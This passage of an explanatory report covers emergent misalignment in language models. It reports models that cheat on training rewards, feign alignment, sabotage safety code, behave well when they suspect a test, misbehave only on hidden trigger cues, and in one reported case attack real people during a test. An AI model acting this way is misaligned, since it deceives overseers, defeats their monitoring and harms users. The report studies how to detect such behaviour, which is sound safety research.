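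In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the phrase was present, so ordinary testing without the phrase would have missed the problem.

### Replications

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four large models, with secure code as the control. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more aligned answers.

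| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The control, training on secure code, matters most for Qwen3. Its score fell by 32.1 points after training on insecure code and by 11.0 points after training on secure code. Without the control, an investigator would blame the insecure code for the whole fall. None of the four models showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so an operator who monitored only ability would have seen no change.

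Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, which fits the Qwen results in the table. Three other open models showed the effect in one of two training runs.

A small model that stays aligned after training on insecure code may still become misaligned after training on bad medical advice, because the training data matter as well as the model's size. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got more misalignment from bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car repair than from insecure code. They also cite a model with only 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

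Emergent misalignment also tends to appear late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task before it became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. A developer who tests a copy from halfway through training could therefore pass a model whose final version is misaligned.

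### Cheating during ordinary training

Few developers would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code. A more likely source of emergent misalignment is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a test program exit early so that it reports success.

Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers taught a model several ways to cheat, through either invented documents or its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and its scores on unrelated tests of misalignment got worse. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on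 code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

Safety training on ordinary chats then made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. An investigator who finds no misalignment in a chatbot therefore cannot assume that a coding agent with the same weights is aligned.

The tasks were realistic, but the researchers had given the model knowledge of how to cheat, so the study shows that misalignment can arise this way but not how often developers will encounter it. In attempts to repeat the study with open models, the models have learned to cheat reliably, but the wider misalignment has been inconsistent or almost absent.

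Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a narrower effect. They examined a version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks because the grader was weak. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, which measures malicious or illegal suggestions. But compared with a version trained under a stricter grader, it more often gave confident answers that would have required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks to make a system faster.

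A monitor that checks only for villainous answers would miss other kinds of misaligned behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark that measures eight kinds separately, compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, and reports refusals separately. This is more useful for finding the cause of a change than a single misalignment rate, because two models with the same rate may misbehave in quite different ways.

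### Looking inside the model

Wang and colleagues also searched for the change inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The search had four steps:

1. Run 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and record how active each of 2.1 million features is.
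2. Keep the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.
3. Add each one artificially to the original model to see if it produces misaligned answers, and subtract the strongest ones from the misaligned models to see if the answers improve.
4. Read the texts that activate the features that pass.

The strongest feature responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These results are much better evidence that the feature causes misalignment than finding that the two rise together. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers made the imitation more likely in all contexts.

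#### A warning before the behaviour changes

The feature's activity sometimes rose before the behavioural tests showed any misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, its activity rose substantially at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score first rose at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings, a format that resembled the training data. The two groups diluted the bad code with different harmless examples, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the feature's alarm at 5% may not have been false, and that the behavioural test may have missed real misalignment.

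Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start from a written description of a trait, such as malice or flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the calculation. An automated procedure collects the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

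To monitor an update, a developer can run the same prompts through both versions and measure how far the activity has moved along v:

shift = (h_new − h_old) · v / |v|

Here h is the average activity, and a positive shift means movement towards the trait. The developer can take this measurement before the model starts its answer, and does not need a misaligned model to build the vector. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise extracts its persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. However, a vector covers only the trait somebody thought to describe.

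Searching for any change at all has the opposite problem, because it turns up many irrelevant changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in several open models after harmful fine-tuning. Most concerned things like the structure of the conversation. Among the relevant ones, features for jailbreaks and manipulation rose while those for refusal and crisis response fell, but someone had to read through the list to see this pattern.

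Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew what bad behaviour to look for, and they compared a model before and after a short fine-tuning run. A new model version, by contrast, may differ from the previous one in thousands of harmless ways.

#### Who can look

Both methods require access to the model's internal activity, so only the provider can use them on a closed model such as GPT-4o, though anyone with enough computing power can use them on a model with public weights. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service cannot inspect the fine-tuned model's internal activity, even though the company's own training data may cause the misalignment. It can still train a second copy on harmless examples of the same kind and compare the two models' answers, as Costa and Vicente did with GPT-4o.

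### What it would look like in monitoring data

Everyone else has to rely on behavioural evidence. Emergent misalignment should change answers on unrelated subjects, persist in a clean context, and begin when the weights change. Other causes can produce some of the same signs.

| Sign | New system prompt | Deliberate retraining | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers change on unrelated subjects | Possible | Possible | Expected, but unevenly |
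| Persists without prompts, memories or outside text | No | Yes | Usually |
| Begins with new weights | No | Yes | Yes, but people may notice later |
| Harm that the provider would not defend | Possible | Unlikely | Expected |

A change in behaviour across many subjects is only weak evidence of emergent misalignment, since Grok's altered instructions also affected unrelated subjects. The harms that emergent misalignment produces also vary with the training data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. An investigator should therefore look for several kinds of harm across several subjects, and not expect all of them to increase together.

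A clean context is a better test, but an outsider cannot remove a hidden prompt that the provider adds. If the behaviour persists, the outsider also cannot tell from this whether the provider intended it, since both accidental and intended changes may be in the weights.

The kind of change can help distinguish a deliberate policy from emergent misalignment. A policy usually has a theme that the provider could explain, such as refusing more questions about toxins. If the new version also starts recommending fraud to people who need money, a policy no longer makes sense as an explanation. A rise in polite refusals alone suggests a policy, because harmful fine-tuning more often lowers refusals of dangerous requests, as Kaplan found with Qwen3.5-9B.

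Logprob tracking did poorly at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, the method Schreiber and Goldstein used to produce misalignment, so when it detects no change, that is weak evidence that the weights are the same. If a new version is misaligned, the misalignment is only one of many differences between it and the old version.

Large differences between a model's repeated answers to the same question might also help distinguish harmful training from harmless retraining. Costa and Vicente asked models to play 100 characters and answer each question about morals ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. For GPT-4o, the highest and lowest answers from the same character to the same question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after fine-tuning on insecure code, in 2 cases after fine-tuning on secure code, and in none before fine-tuning. Smaller differences were common after both kinds of training,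 so an auditor should count the large ones. The test needs only the model's text output, but nobody has shown that it works on an ordinary product update.

### Misalignment that depends on a cue

The clean-context test can also give the wrong result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary, helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers used a system prompt to ask for answers in a Python template, the rate rose to 22.3%, although the prompt contained nothing about harm.

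The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip instead.

The same problem affects the founding study's educational control. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the control's data gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned educational purposes. The harmless explanation in the training data had only confined the misalignment to similar contexts.

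Later training can hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, but their test questions contained no coding cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of good chat, and the models still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained such cues. Secure code may work better because it retrains the model in the context where it became misaligned. To check this, researchers would have to test models retrained by each method on prompts with coding cues.

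#### Blaming the prompt

If an operator adopted the Python template some weeks after moving to the 20% model, misaligned answers would start on the day the prompt changed and nearly vanish when the operator removed the template. A removal test like those used on agents' memories would then identify the prompt as the cause.

Running the old model with the new prompt would correct this. If the old model gave no misaligned answers with or without the template, Shapley's rule would attribute about half of the 22.3 points to the new weights and half to the template. Reversing either change would remove nearly all the harm. But the template is an ordinary formatting request that should be safe with any sound model, so the training needs fixing.

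#### How many questions a probe needs

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, an auditor needs to ask about 12 questions if the model gives such answers 22.3% of the time, but about 750 if it gives them 0.4% of the time. Using the right cue therefore helps far more than asking more questions. An outsider does not know what was in the training data, so it makes sense to repeat the standard questions in the formats and subjects that the deployed system handles. For a coding agent, that means putting them inside code files and tool results.

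Misalignment triggered by a rare cue also barely changes a weekly average. If one request in a hundred contained the cue, and only those requests were affected, about 0.22% of all answers would be misaligned, even though requests with the cue would get misaligned answers about one time in five.

### When the model recognises the test

A test question can itself act as a cue. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

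A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic has tried to measure how often models do act on it, using tools that read their internal activity during audits. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the behaviour, or even in which direction.

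In the worst case, a misaligned model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected one 96% of the time and otherwise gave misaligned answers to 20% of a probe's questions, the auditor would see a rate of 0.8%. The auditor would then need about 370 questions, instead of 14, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this.

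Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

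A bad test result is still a concern even if the model thought nothing was real, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such results as important evidence. A good result deserves more suspicion, because the model may have recognised the test. An operator can make tests harder to recognise by replaying stored requests from real customers. Measuring the model's internal features is a useful second check, since they might show a shift even when the model behaves well during a test. However, researchers have to choose prompts for that measurement too.

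### Cases outside the laboratory

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI attributed the changes in Claude, ChatGPT and Grok in 2025 and 2026 to server faults, harness changes, training rewards and altered instructions. None of those incidents is a confirmed case of emergent misalignment. The goblin habit is the most similar, because a reward meant for one personality seems to have affected the others, but talking about goblins is not harmful.

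The incident in AISI's test is not a confirmed case either. It was a serious failure of alignment, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other providers, so an accident in one company's fine-tuning is a less plausible explanation.

OpenAI found something closer in a version of GPT-4o that it had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, and used only for internal evaluations. Wang and colleagues report that the model gave misaligned answers to 7% of their test prompts. About half of those answers recommended suicide, with instructions, in response to a harmless question about a problem in the user's life. OpenAI had not known about this behaviour and thinks it probably spread from the training to answer everything. But the misalignment was limited to a few narrow areas, so it was not broad enough to count as emergent misalignment.

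To confirm emergent misalignment in a publicly available service, the provider would have to show that the new weights produce several kinds of harmful behaviour, either with the old prompt and no outside text or with a cue that doesn't trigger such behaviour in the old model. It would then have to retrain from the earlier snapshot without the suspected data or reward and find that the harmful behaviour did not appear. Outsiders could run the first test while both snapshots remained available, but only the provider could do the retraining.
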